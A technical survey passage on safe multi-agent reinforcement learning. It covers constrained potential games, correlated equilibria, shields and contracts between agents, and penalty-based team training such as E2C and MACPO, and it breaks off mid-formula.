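The difference between 3.09 and 3.5 arises because the agents randomise separately. With the 70.7% policies, they choose different actions about 41% of the time, and earn only 2 when they do. If they instead shared a coin and both played action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, their actions would always match, and they would earn an average of 3.5, the dual value, at a cost of ½.

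The problem doesn't arise for a single agent that controls both actions, because it can toss the coin itself. More generally, Alatur and colleagues note that the best plan for one large agent assigns probabilities to combinations of actions, and independent policies may not be able to reproduce those probabilities.

The coin plan is a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning that a signal tells each agent what to do and no agent gains by disobeying. An agent that sees tails knows its partner will play action 2, so switching to action 1 would cut its reward from 4 to 2. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, give a penalty method for finding such equilibria in polynomial time. Researchers don't expect a polynomial-time method to exist for Nash equilibria in general. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting policy's constraint violation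 that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, so a hundred times as many iterations cut the bound to a tenth.

The agents must see the same signal whenever they act. A shared list of random numbers and synchronised clocks would be enough for many robots. But the coin helps only if the limit is on the average cost, since the agents still incur a cost of 1 in half of all rounds. If the cost represents a crash that must never happen, the best they can do is keep playing action 1.

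### One agent changes at a time

Alatur and colleagues' algorithm looks directly for a Nash equilibrium with independent policies:

1. The agents start with a joint policy that they know to be feasible.
2. Each agent works out the best policy it could adopt within the limit if nobody else changed.
3. The agents compare their gains. The agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy, and the others keep their old ones.
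4. They repeat this until no agent has found a gain of more than ε/2.

Only one agent changes its policy at a time, so each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in a stationary environment. The team is also within the shared limit after every change, because the agent making the change takes the others' current policies into account.

The potential function Φ guarantees that the process ends. If each run has H steps and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, replacing the policies of n agents one after another can raise Φ by at most nH in total. Every accepted change raises Φ by more than ε/2, so there can be at most 2nH/ε changes. With two agents, six steps per run and ε = 0.1, the limit is 240 changes. Each agent solves its own problem to within ε/2, so when the process ends, no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

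The equilibrium they reach may not be the best one. If the two agents in the example start by playing action 2 half the time, one of them switches to playing it all the time. The reward is then 3 and the cost is at the limit. The other agent can't play action 2 more often without breaking the limit, and playing it less often would lower the reward. The first agent doesn't gain by switching back either, so the process stops at 3 instead of 3.09. If both start with action 1, they never leave it because, as in the climbing game, neither agent gains by switching first.

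The agents must also stay within the limit between turns. Suppose three 60-kilogram robots stand on the bridge that bears 100 kilograms. If one leaves, the load is still 120 kilograms, so no single robot can bring it under the limit. Alatur and colleagues warn that if their algorithm allowed even small violations between turns, it could get stuck in a joint policy that breaks the limit.

Finding a feasible starting policy is NP-hard even for two players when the constraints contain products of their strategies, such as pq, as Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*. It is easier when there is only one limit and a model of the environment is available, because one can then treat the team as a single agent and minimise the cost. This problem always has a deterministic solution, which splits into a separate policy for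 each agent. Agents that are still learning how their environment works have no such model, so their starting policy must come from elsewhere.

### Learning during a turn

In the basic algorithm, agents calculate their new policies from a known model. Alatur and colleagues also consider agents that know the rewards and costs but not how their actions change the state, and give two bounds on the number of samples needed in this case.

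With a simulator that can start from any state, the number grows roughly as

H⁸ / (ε³ζ²),

where ζ is a safety margin. An agent must always be able to bring the expected cost down to ζ below the limit, whatever the others do. Mistakes in the simulator do no damage, so only the policies that the agents adopt need to be safe.

Without a simulator, the agents have to learn from real runs. The agent whose turn it is uses DOPE, an existing single-agent algorithm for safe exploration, while the others keep their policies fixed. The number of samples then grows roughly as

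H¹⁰ / (ε⁵c²),

where c is at most ζ. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the simulator bound by 1,000 and the safe-exploration bound by 100,000. The number of samples also grows with the square of the number of states, instead of in direct proportion to it.

These bounds are far too high to use for planning a real experiment. Before adopting a policy, the agents run it many times to estimate its reward. For two agents, six steps, ε at 0.1 and a 5% allowance for failure, the formula gives about 1.4 million runs per policy. Over the maximum number of turns, this adds up to about two billion runs, not counting exploration. The agents would probably need far fewer in practice, but the theorem doesn't give that number.

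Safe exploration also needs an extra assumption. On its turn, each agent must have a policy that brings the expected cost to at least c below the limit, for any policies of the others that could be part of a feasible joint policy. In the two-agent game, action 1 always does this because it reduces the cost to 0. With three or more agents, the assumption can easily fail. Suppose the limit covers all collisions among three robots, and two of them collide with each other often enough to reach it. The third robot can't prevent those collisions, so none of its policies can bring the cost below the limit. The method therefore suits hazards that any one agent can reduce by itself, such as a bridge that fails only if the whole team stands on it.

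When these assumptions hold, the agents can explore without trying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit, with high probability.

### The grid experiment

Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 4 by 4 grid. Two agents start in the same corner and have six steps to collect rewards, the largest of which is 10 at a target cell. They must maximise the sum of their rewards while keeping the expected number of collisions to at most 0.1. A collision happens whenever both agents are in the same cell, except at the start and the target.

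Over 20 runs of the algorithm, the agents started with a cost of 0 and ended with an average close to the limit of 0.1. Their final policies lead to one collision with probability 0.1, but one of the solutions to the penalised problem leads to a collision every time, which is ten times the limit.

The agents used almost the entire allowance because taking some risk of collision brought them more reward. A designer who sets the limit at 0.1 should therefore expect a collision in about one run out of ten.

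A second test had eight agents that each preferred to choose the same action as the others. If more than four chose the same action at the first step in an unsafe state, the cost was 1, and the limit on the average cost was 0.5. The agents again settled on an equilibrium. However, as the paper describes the game, it starts in the unsafe state only half the time and can incur a cost only at the first step. The average cost could not exceed 0.5 whatever the agents did, so this test is weak evidence that the algorithm enforces a limit.

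The results of both experiments support turn-taking as a way to coordinate policy changes. However, they don't test safe exploration, because the agents already knew how their actions changed the state.

### Changing policies at the same time

Turn-taking is slow because only one agent changes its policy in each round. It also requires the agents to agree on a schedule and compare their gains. In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) let all agents learn at once. Each agent observes the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost, but not what the others do.

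The idea is to make large joint changes harder to justify. Let V(π) be the expected cost of a joint policy π. When the team moves from π_t to a new joint policy, it aims for one that satisfies

V(π) + |π − π_t|²/(2η) + β ≤ α,

where β is a small extra margin and η controls the penalty for distance. A joint policy far from the current one must therefore have a lower expected cost.

To find such a policy, each agent repeatedly compares the estimated cost with a temporary limit. If the cost is below that limit, the agent takes a small step towards higher reward. Otherwise, it takes a small step towards lower cost. The temporary limit starts loose and gradually tightens, so the policies the agents try during learning can break the real limit. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the main rounds produces an approximate equilibrium within the real limit. If the agents have to estimate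 costs and rewards from samples, that guarantee holds only in expectation.

The sample bound grows as 1/ε⁷, compared with 1/ε⁵ for safe turn-taking. Jordan and colleagues also assume a strictly feasible starting policy and a margin condition similar to Alatur and colleagues'. The agents are not fully independent, because they must all run the same algorithm and the proof requires them to pick the same random step when they choose which recent policy to keep. In simulations of two, four and eight factories that paid a pollution tax, the factories reached an equilibrium that approximately met a shared production minimum.

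Jordan and Kamgarpour do keep every joint policy feasible while all the agents change at once. In their method, each agent adds to its own reward a term equal to

η × log(remaining margin).

In the two-agent game, the margin is ½ − pq. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which gives the agents a stronger and stronger reason to back away. The agents also take smaller steps when the margin is small or the team is large, so that even if they all move in the worst direction, together they use up at most half of the remaining margin in one step. The robot that may cover at most half of its distance to the wall follows the same rule. The agents can follow it without exchanging messages because they all observe the same margin.

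If two agents start by playing action 2 half the time and update simultaneously, they both play it more often in equal small steps. With η at 0.01, each settles at playing action 2 about 70.3% of the time, which earns 3.08 at a cost of 0.494. Taking turns from the same start earns only 3, because the first agent to move uses up the whole allowance. Small simultaneous steps therefore do better here, although agents that start with action 1 still stay with it.

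Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that the agents reach an ε-approximate equilibrium in a number of iterations that grows as 1/ε³. But the theorem applies only to games without a changing state, and each agent must know exactly how a small change in its strategy would affect its reward and the cost. The method therefore solves the problem of coordinating the agents' changes, but Jordan and Kamgarpour leave learning from noisy trials for future work.

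In one simulation, five players sent traffic through a network in which two links had limited capacity, and the traffic never exceeded either limit. Because the players chose amounts of traffic instead of probabilities, the limits applied to the actual load in every round rather than to an average.

### Limits on the total violation

Other methods let agents break the limit while they learn but bound the total violation. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, explain why this is attractive for a single learner whose losses change over time. In some problems, no learner that stays safe in every round can bring its average regret close to zero, even with a safe starting point. Much of the difficulty disappears if the limit only has to hold on average over all rounds.

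A bound on the total violation can mean different things, depending on whether safe rounds make up for unsafe ones. The table shows four ways to play the two-agent game for 100 rounds. The excess in a round is the expected cost of the policies used in that round minus ½.

| Behaviour | Average reward | Total excess if safe rounds offset unsafe ones | Total excess without offsetting | Rounds in which both play action 2 |
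|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play action 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each plays action 2 with probability 70.7% | 3.09 | 0 | 0 | about 50 |
| They alternate between (1,1) and (2,2) | 3.5 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Both always play action 2 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls the total with offsetting *soft violation* and the total without it *hard violation*. Soft violation can be zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes, as it does for the agents that alternate. A penalty method can easily produce this pattern. If the penalty rises after a round above the limit and falls after a round below it, the penalty keeps crossing 1, and the agents switch between (2,2) and (1,1).

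Harm can still occur when the hard violation is zero. The agents that randomise separately have no excess in any round, yet they incur the cost about as often as the agents that alternate.

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) bounds the soft violation for two opponents who share a limit, such as a common budget. One player's gain is the other's loss, each controls its own state, and neither knows at first how its actions change that state. Both the regret and the soft violation grow at most in proportion to √T over T episodes. The bound on the average violation per episode is therefore a tenth as large after 10,000 episodes as after 100. Individual episodes can still go far over the limit if other episodes stay below it.

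Maddux and Kamgarpour (2023) give a stricter bound in *Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints*, because safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones. They call their method "no-violation", but violations can still happen; the term means that the average violation tends to zero as the game continues.

Maddux and Kamgarpour's players estimate the unknown limits with Gaussian processes, as the drones in SafeMaC do, but act on the optimistic end of the error bar. If a player estimates that an action exceeds the limit by 0.2, give or take 0.3, it may try the action because the true excess could be −0.1. A SafeMaC drone would not try it because the excess could be 0.5. The optimistic players need no safe starting point, but they learn about some limits by breaking them. The paper's example is heating a building, where a slightly uncomfortable temperature is tolerable for a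 while.

Each limit in the model depends on a player's own action and on outside conditions such as the weather, but not on what the other players do. The bound therefore doesn't cover hazards like the bridge or the unsafe combination in the two-agent game.

### Successors since 2024

Some recent work looks for conditions under which penalty methods succeed. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025 conference paper) studies a limit that depends on the actions of all agents. It uses a *Slater condition*, which requires a positive safety margin, to ensure strong duality. A margin alone can't be enough for independent policies, because strong duality fails in the two-agent game even though either agent can always create a margin of ½ by playing action 1. The result must therefore depend on a further restriction or allow a wider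 range of policies.

In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025) also build the penalties into the agents' rewards and let the agents play the resulting game. One application is a team of autonomous agents with limits on energy and time. A penalty discourages violations during learning but does not rule them out.

Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, also have one agent at a time find its best policy against the others, but do not require an exact potential function. The change in the potential may differ from the agent's gain by up to a fixed error. If the error is at most 0.02 and an agent gains 0.05, the potential still rises by at least 0.03, so the argument that the process must end holds for gains larger than the error. Each agent uses a single-agent solver that is approximately correct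 with high probability. Whether the team stays within the limit between changes therefore depends on whether the solver returns strictly feasible policies or only nearly feasible ones.

Recent work on learning without turns has mostly left out safety limits. In *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, Etesami (2026) lets every agent update its policy after each step using only its own observed costs. Apart from fixed error terms, the bound on the average distance from equilibrium over T steps shrinks only as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, Etesami (2026) obtains a faster rate of 1/√T for agents that each control their own state, but in general the result guarantees only a weak form of correlated equilibrium.

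Neither of Etesami's methods includes a safety limit, so neither bounds violations. Adding a limit on average cost would be difficult, because the agents change their policies after every step and never keep a joint policy long enough to measure its average cost.

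## Shields that rest on promises between agents

A limit on average cost permits an occasional crash, but some combinations of actions must never happen, even while the agents know very little. A *shield* is built from a formal specification and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation of it. It works much like a safety filter, but usually handles a finite list of situations and actions rather than correcting continuous movements.

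ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built early shields for teams of learning agents. They adapted a single-agent method introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). In the simplest team example, a blue and an orange agent share a row of six cells. Each can move left, move right or stay, and they must never collide.

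### From a rule to a shield

The designer first writes the safety rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the rule against collisions is roughly

G ¬(blue and orange are in the same cell).

The full version also forbids moves in which the agents would pass through each other. A rule can also refer to timing, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens. A small state machine can check such a rule during a run, in this case just by counting seconds. All these rules have the form "nothing bad ever happens", so a violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing that follows can undo it.

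Next, the designer makes a simplified model of the environment. For the two agents, the model needs only the distance between them and how each pair of moves changes that distance. It leaves out goals and rewards, which the agents still have to learn. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, but it must include every possible outcome.

A program then treats safety as a game in which the environment may produce any outcome the model allows. It finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agents can stay safe whatever the environment does. It starts with all the states that break no rule, then repeatedly removes any state where every action could lead outside the remaining set, until no such state is left.

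The repetition matters because a shield, like a safety filter, has to act early. Suppose that at each step a robot can change its speed by at most 1, then moves as many cells as its new speed, and falls off a cliff if it reaches the edge. If it is one cell from the edge at speed 2, it will fall even if it brakes, so the first pass removes that state. If it is three cells from the edge at speed 3, braking as hard as it can leads to the state the first pass removed, so the second pass removes this one too.

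The shield blocks every action that might lead out of the winning region. It can give the agents a list of safe actions before they choose, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If the orange agent tries to move into the blue agent's cell, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield keeps it in place and gives it a penalty of 1.

### One shield for the team, or several

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' *central shield* checks the whole team's joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes as few agents' actions as possible. In four mazes with two agents, learners with a central shield never collided, while the same learners without one averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions in tests after 1,000 training episodes. Heavier penalties for collisions did not solve the problem for a simpler kind of learner, which stopped pursuing its goal on two of the maps.

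A central shield scales as badly as a learner that treats the team as one large agent, because both have to cover every combination of actions. The researchers could not build a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

An alternative is a set of *factored shields*, each of which guards one block of the grid and checks only the agents inside it. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Four agents with factored shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, they had about 207 in one task and 14,419 in another. But each shield can handle only a limited number of agents at once, and the agents still have to report their intended actions before they move.

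*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes that communication. Its algorithm splits a central shield into a separate list of permitted actions for each agent, so that every combination of permitted actions is safe. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action and adds individual actions as long as all the new combinations are safe. In grid tests, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per state and the separate lists allowed 22.07. The average loss is small, but it occurs when agents are close together and most need to coordinate.

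### A bridge with one lane

Suppose two robots wait at opposite ends of the bridge that bears only one of them, and that crossing takes one step.

| | B waits | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | safe | safe |
| **A crosses** | safe | bridge fails |

If each robot's shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, neither robot ever crosses, because each can cross safely only if the other waits. Melcer and colleagues' method would give one robot, say A, right of way. B then has to wait until A has crossed, so if A has no reason to cross, B waits forever.

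Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a game of the same structure. They solve it with a *contract*, which consists of one promise from each agent. On the bridge, A could promise never to cross in even-numbered steps, and B never to cross in odd-numbered ones:

G(even → ¬A crosses) and G(odd → ¬B crosses).

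No step is both odd and even, so the two promises together imply that the robots never cross at the same time. In odd steps, A's shield permits waiting or crossing, while B's permits only waiting. In even steps, these permissions are swapped. Both robots can cross within two steps, although a robot may sometimes have to wait a step while the bridge is empty.

The contract also deals with non-stationarity. Each robot's shield enforces its promise even when the robot's policy changes, so the other robot can rely on that promise. A does not need to predict what B will do in odd steps, because B's shield prevents B from crossing then.

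### Promises that depend on each other

Each robot on the bridge can keep its promise without help, but in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), some promises depend on others. In its example, each car in a line must stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. A middle car cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to move. Its shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit it, which that car's own shield guarantees. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption.

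This made the shields much faster to compute. For three cars, a central shield took 78 minutes even with the maximum gap cut to 50 metres, while separate shields took 3 seconds. The separate shields also let Brorholt and colleagues train the cars one at a time from front to back, so each learned behind cars whose policies no longer changed. In a line of ten cars, this reduced the total following distance, which the cars learned to minimise, to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving within the shields. A single learner that controlled all the cars did hardly better than random driving.

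Brorholt and colleagues put the promises in a fixed order because circular reasoning is unsound in general. For example, if each robot at the bridge promises to cross eventually, provided the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

Promises that nothing bad will happen are different, because a failure must have a first moment. Suppose two robots carry a table, and each can keep its end level for the next second if the other end is level now. Each promise depends on the other, so neither can be established first. But if both ends start level, they are level after one second, therefore after two, and so on, so there is no first second in which an end could tilt. The argument fails if the promises depend on each other within the same step, because then both could fail together.

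### How to certify a contract

Adalat and colleagues avoid that problem by checking all the promises at once:

1. They check that the promises together imply the team's safety rule.
2. They combine the model of the environment with a state machine for each promise. Each combined state records the situation and whether every promise still holds.
3. They keep a combined state only if no promise has failed and they can give each agent a non-empty list of actions such that every combination leads to states they have kept. They repeat this until no more states drop out.
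4. They certify the contract if the starting state is among those left.

The main theorem is that if a team starts in such a state and every agent chooses from its own list, all the promises and the safety rule hold in every possible run. The theorem has no allowance for failure like the Mars rover's δ. The proof is by induction over time steps. The team starts in the winning region, and every permitted combination of actions keeps it there.

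The model must include every outcome that matters for the promises. Each agent must also be able to work out its current list from what it has observed. On the bridge, this requires the robots' clocks to agree, or both robots might treat the same step as their own.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how much observation can matter. They guide two "blind" agents past each other with a prescribed sequence of safe positions, so each agent only has to track the current step. For less predictable situations, they tested shields on two agents that moved at random on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, 72.7% of runs ended in a collision. With their least restrictive shield and a view of two cells, no runs did, and both agents reached their targets in 92.9% of runs. When the agents were blind,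 both reached their targets in 29.5% of runs, and in 32.5% the shield found no action that was sure to be safe. The paper counts those failures separately from collisions, but a real robot would still have to act without knowing that its action was safe.

Adalat and colleagues collect the certified contracts in a library. Their second theorem concerns what the team might lose by using these contracts. If one of them always permits the actions of the best safe deterministic joint policy, the best policy available through the library is as good as the best safe policy overall. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem is mainly useful as a guide to what the library needs to contain. If the best plan is for B to cross in step 1, a library whose only contract reserves odd steps for A rules that plan out. A contract that permitted only the best action in each state would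 meet the theorem's condition, but it would leave the agents nothing to explore and require the designer to know the best policy in advance.

The team tries different contracts to learn which works best. A bandit algorithm picks a contract for five or ten episodes, records the team's reward, and gradually gives old results less weight because the agents' policies keep improving. A third theorem shows that changing contracts is safe if the agents do it only between episodes. If one robot at the bridge switched to the opposite schedule a step before the other, both could cross at the same time. No theorem guarantees that the algorithm will settle on the best contract.

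### Six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with two or three learning agents each.

| Environment | Safety rule | Contracts checked | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep every gap within its limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | Keep each agent's reserved route clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland (trains) | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
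| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to collect food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | No unloaded robot blocks one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through. An ordinary shield has no guarantee that the other two will stay on their plates, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. Under the contract, they promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

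The comparison covered 15 algorithms: five ordinary learners, three that used penalties or constraints on violations, five with ordinary shields and two with contracts. Each ran three times for a million steps. Where separate worst-case shields were possible, contracts earned more reward and approached the results of a shielded learner that controlled the whole team. In Connector and RWARE, no separate worst-case shields exist for the chosen rules, so contracts made shielding possible without central control. The paper reports rewards as learning curves and gives no table of final values, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

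Contracts added little to training time. One of the two contract learners took at most about four minutes longer per run than the same learner without a shield, in runs of roughly an hour. This excludes the time spent building the library.

Brorholt and colleagues' shields use promises in a fixed order, but none of the 15 algorithms did. The experiments therefore show that promises help, but not how much more circular promises help than fixed-order ones. The Pressure Plate contract would probably work in a fixed order too, because the agents on the plates can stay there whatever the runner does.

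### Who writes the promises

Brorholt and colleagues write the promises by hand and call finding them "an art". Adalat and colleagues' program searches for promises by combining statements that people have defined, such as "train 1 yields to train 2", but defining these statements already solves much of the coordination problem.

The search also covered only formulas with at most one operator applied to a basic statement. To find the bridge contract, it would need a ready-made statement such as "A is keeping to its turn". In each environment, at most two of the retained contracts were stricter than the safety rule itself. The results therefore give little evidence about how well the bandit algorithm would choose from a large and varied library.

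Certification is still computed centrally, even though the agents act separately afterwards. If the environment has 1,000 states and each agent's promise needs a three-state machine, there are 9,000 combined states with two agents and about 59 million with ten. In practice, the number of environment states would also grow with the number of agents.

### Broken promises and wrong models

Suppose a fault in B's shield lets B drive onto the bridge in an odd step. A may be crossing at that moment, in which case the bridge would fail. The worst-case shield would have kept A off the bridge. The contract lets A cross, but A's safety then depends on B. In a larger team, if one shield is faulty, the theorem no longer guarantees any agent's safety.

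A shield could at least detect that an assumption has failed. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a single agent that controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, its behaviour is undefined. The repair system detects this, pauses the agent and weakens the assumption. No controller can then satisfy both rules, so the system must weaken one of them as well. The resulting rules are consistent but possibly less safe. On the bridge, the repair would come too late if the first sign of a failed assumption was B driving on while A was crossing.

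The shields can fail at the bridge even if both robots keep their promises. The model assumes that crossing takes one step, but if the deck is wet and A needs two, A is still on the bridge when B's turn comes. Such modelling mistakes are easy to make. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones, even though their main examples were simple grids with two agents.

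### What the agents can still learn

Shielded agents can start without knowing the rewards, how likely each possible outcome is, or what policies their teammates will adopt. But the designer must already know which outcomes are possible and which are dangerous. Unlike the drones in SafeMaC, which discover where the storms are, the robots at the bridge have to be told that it can hold only one of them. Contracts therefore remove much of the danger that comes from uncertainty about other agents, but the designer must resolve uncertainty about physical hazards beforehand.

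*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement for a single agent. Its method estimates the probability of each outcome from samples, with a margin of error, and builds a shield that is safe for every set of probabilities within that margin. The guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and the agent earns more reward as samples accumulate. Adalat and colleagues list probabilistic promises as future work for teams.

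*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) describes shields that need neither a model nor a written rule. These shields learn from violations, so the agents stop colliding only after some collisions.

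## Teams trained with a limit on total harm

Most teams controlled by neural networks learn about danger from violations, much as Melcer and colleagues' learned shields do. They practise in a simulator, where accidents do no damage, and their designers limit the average amount of harm per run. Under this limit, agents that learn early to avoid accidents may never find out how to work together. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) address this problem with E2C, a method that combines a penalty for harm with a reward for observing new things.

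### A penalty that adjusts itself

E2C builds on MAPPO, a common algorithm that trains agents with information about the whole team and then lets each act on its own observations.

To limit harm, Aydeniz and colleagues count a cost for each unsafe event, such as a collision, and use the penalty method with a price of λ per unit of cost. They adjust λ after each episode. With the paper's learning rate, the rule is

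new λ = λ + 0.05 × (cost − limit),

except that λ never falls below zero. Suppose the limit is 20 and λ is 1. An episode with a cost of 30 raises λ to 1.5, and a later one with a cost of 16 lowers it to 1.3. While the team keeps exceeding the limit, the penalty keeps growing. If the team stays below the limit for long enough, the penalty disappears and only the reward counts. Alatur and colleagues proved that penalty methods can return policies that break the limit, so the evidence for E2C has to come from experiments.

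### Why a cautious team may stand still

In E2C's main test, a group of rovers explores an area with several points of interest. The team earns a reward only if three or four rovers observe the same point at once, and it learns the result only at the end of the episode. The rovers have to come close together to earn the reward, which also makes them more likely to collide.

Suppose that early in training each rover is near a given point in one step out of 10, independently of the others. A given pair is there together in one step out of 100, but a given group of four in only one step out of 10,000. The rovers therefore have many chances to collide before they first earn the reward, so the penalty teaches them to stay apart before they can learn that meeting is rewarded.

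In two other tasks, the agents had to reach a landmark or catch a faster opponent while that opponent was learning too. Agents with a penalty but without E2C's bonus stood still early in training to avoid collisions, and ended up failing the task.

### A reward for new observations

A popular way to encourage exploration is to reward *policy entropy*, which measures how evenly an agent's choices are spread over the possible actions. This bonus favours agents that act less predictably, but random actions cause accidents, and under a strict limit those accidents increase the penalty.

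E2C instead rewards the entropy of an agent's *observations*. An agent can see many different things while acting quite predictably, like a lawnmower that crosses a field in straight lines. Aydeniz and colleagues estimate how new an observation is in two ways:

- For the rovers, they sort observations into coarse categories and count how often the agent has had the same one in the current episode. The bonus is 1 divided by this count, so it falls from 1 to ½ and then to ⅓. They also multiply it by the value of the point of interest, which directs the search towards places that matter for the task.
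- In the other tasks, an observation is a longer list of numbers that hardly ever repeats exactly. Aydeniz and colleagues measure the distance D from the new observation to its fifth or tenth nearest neighbour among earlier ones, and set the bonus to log(D + 1). An observation with D at 0.1 earns about 0.10, and one with D at 2 earns 1.10.

The bonus does not depend on danger, so an agent can earn it for a collision that produces an observation new to that agent. Only the penalty discourages this, and it rises only after the team has caused harm. E2C can help a team find cooperative behaviour despite the penalty, but it does not help the team avoid the first accident.

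### One limit for the team or one for each agent

Earlier constrained methods usually gave each agent its own limit. Aydeniz and colleagues compare this with a *team constraint*, a single limit on the team's total harm. To make the comparison fair, they set each agent's limit to the team limit divided by the number of agents.

Suppose three robots have a team limit of 6 collisions per run on average, or 2 each. They can finish their task only if one robot goes through a cluttered passage to open a gate.

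| Plan | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Total | Limit of 2 each | Team limit of 6 | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A opens the gate | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | broken | met | finished |
| All three stay back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | met | met | not finished |

Individual limits rule out the only plan that works, even though its total number of collisions is within the team's limit. A team limit permits that plan, but it would also let robot A have all 6 collisions. If a robot breaks down after 5 collisions, the designer needs an individual limit as well.

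A team constraint also does not specify which agent should change its behaviour. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) give the example of three robots pushing a large load past an obstacle. One has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty when the load hits the obstacle, the penalty also discourages the two that were right to push forwards from doing so, and the team can get stuck.

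Zheng and colleagues' method counts harm only when a violation becomes worse than any earlier one in the same run. If the load overlaps the obstacle by 2, 5, 4 and 6 centimetres in successive steps, the harm counted is 2, 3, 0 and 1, which adds up to the worst overlap. The method uses a model of the physics to estimate how strongly each robot's action affected the outcome, and divides the harm in each step accordingly. If the three robots' effects in the second step are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, they are assigned 60%, 30% and 10% of the harm of 3. These shares reflect only the size of a robot's influence, so a robot that was pulling the load away from the obstacle could also receive a large share. Zheng and colleagues leave accounting for the direction of influence to future work.

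### Half the cost of a team without limits

Aydeniz and colleagues tested E2C on teams of six, eight and ten rovers, on three small games with an adversary that also learns, and on two simulated walking robots in which separate agents control different joints. They ran each method ten times.

With the rovers, E2C earned about as much reward as ordinary MAPPO and caused about half as much harm, which is the basis for the paper's claim that E2C reduces unsafe behaviour by up to 50%. The MAPPO team had no safety limit, so a large reduction is not surprising. As the number of rovers grew, the version of E2C with a team limit did better than the one with individual limits. In the games with an adversary, the two versions differed little.

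With six rovers and a strict limit of 2, a team with the penalty and no entropy bonus had a slightly lower cost than E2C but earned much less reward. The team with a policy-entropy bonus did worst. In this test, the main benefit of rewarding new observations was that the rovers still did their job. On the walking robots, E2C had higher rewards and lower costs than the other constrained methods.

All these results come from learning curves, where each point is an average over the previous hundred episodes. They describe behaviour during training, and the paper reports no separate test of the finished policies.

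The limits in the main rover tests were generous, ranging from 20 to 75 per episode of at most 80 steps. Aydeniz and colleagues' formula gives each step's cost 10% less weight than the one before. Under their definition, the team's cost is at most 1 per step, so the weighted total could never exceed 10, which is below all of these limits. The limits make sense only if the experiments counted collisions without this weighting.

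### A promise for every update

E2C penalises harm after it has happened. MACPO, an earlier method from *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), is meant to keep every joint policy within its limits throughout training. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it the first safe algorithm for teams that learn without a model of their environment.

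MACPO uses a *trust region*, a limit on how far a new policy may move from the current one. The agents predict the effect of a change from data they collected with their current policies, so the prediction is reliable only for small changes. They update one after another in random order, and each takes account of the changes already made. The theory rests on a bound for each agent's expected cost:

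new cost ≤ current cost + predicted change + ν × (total change in all policies).

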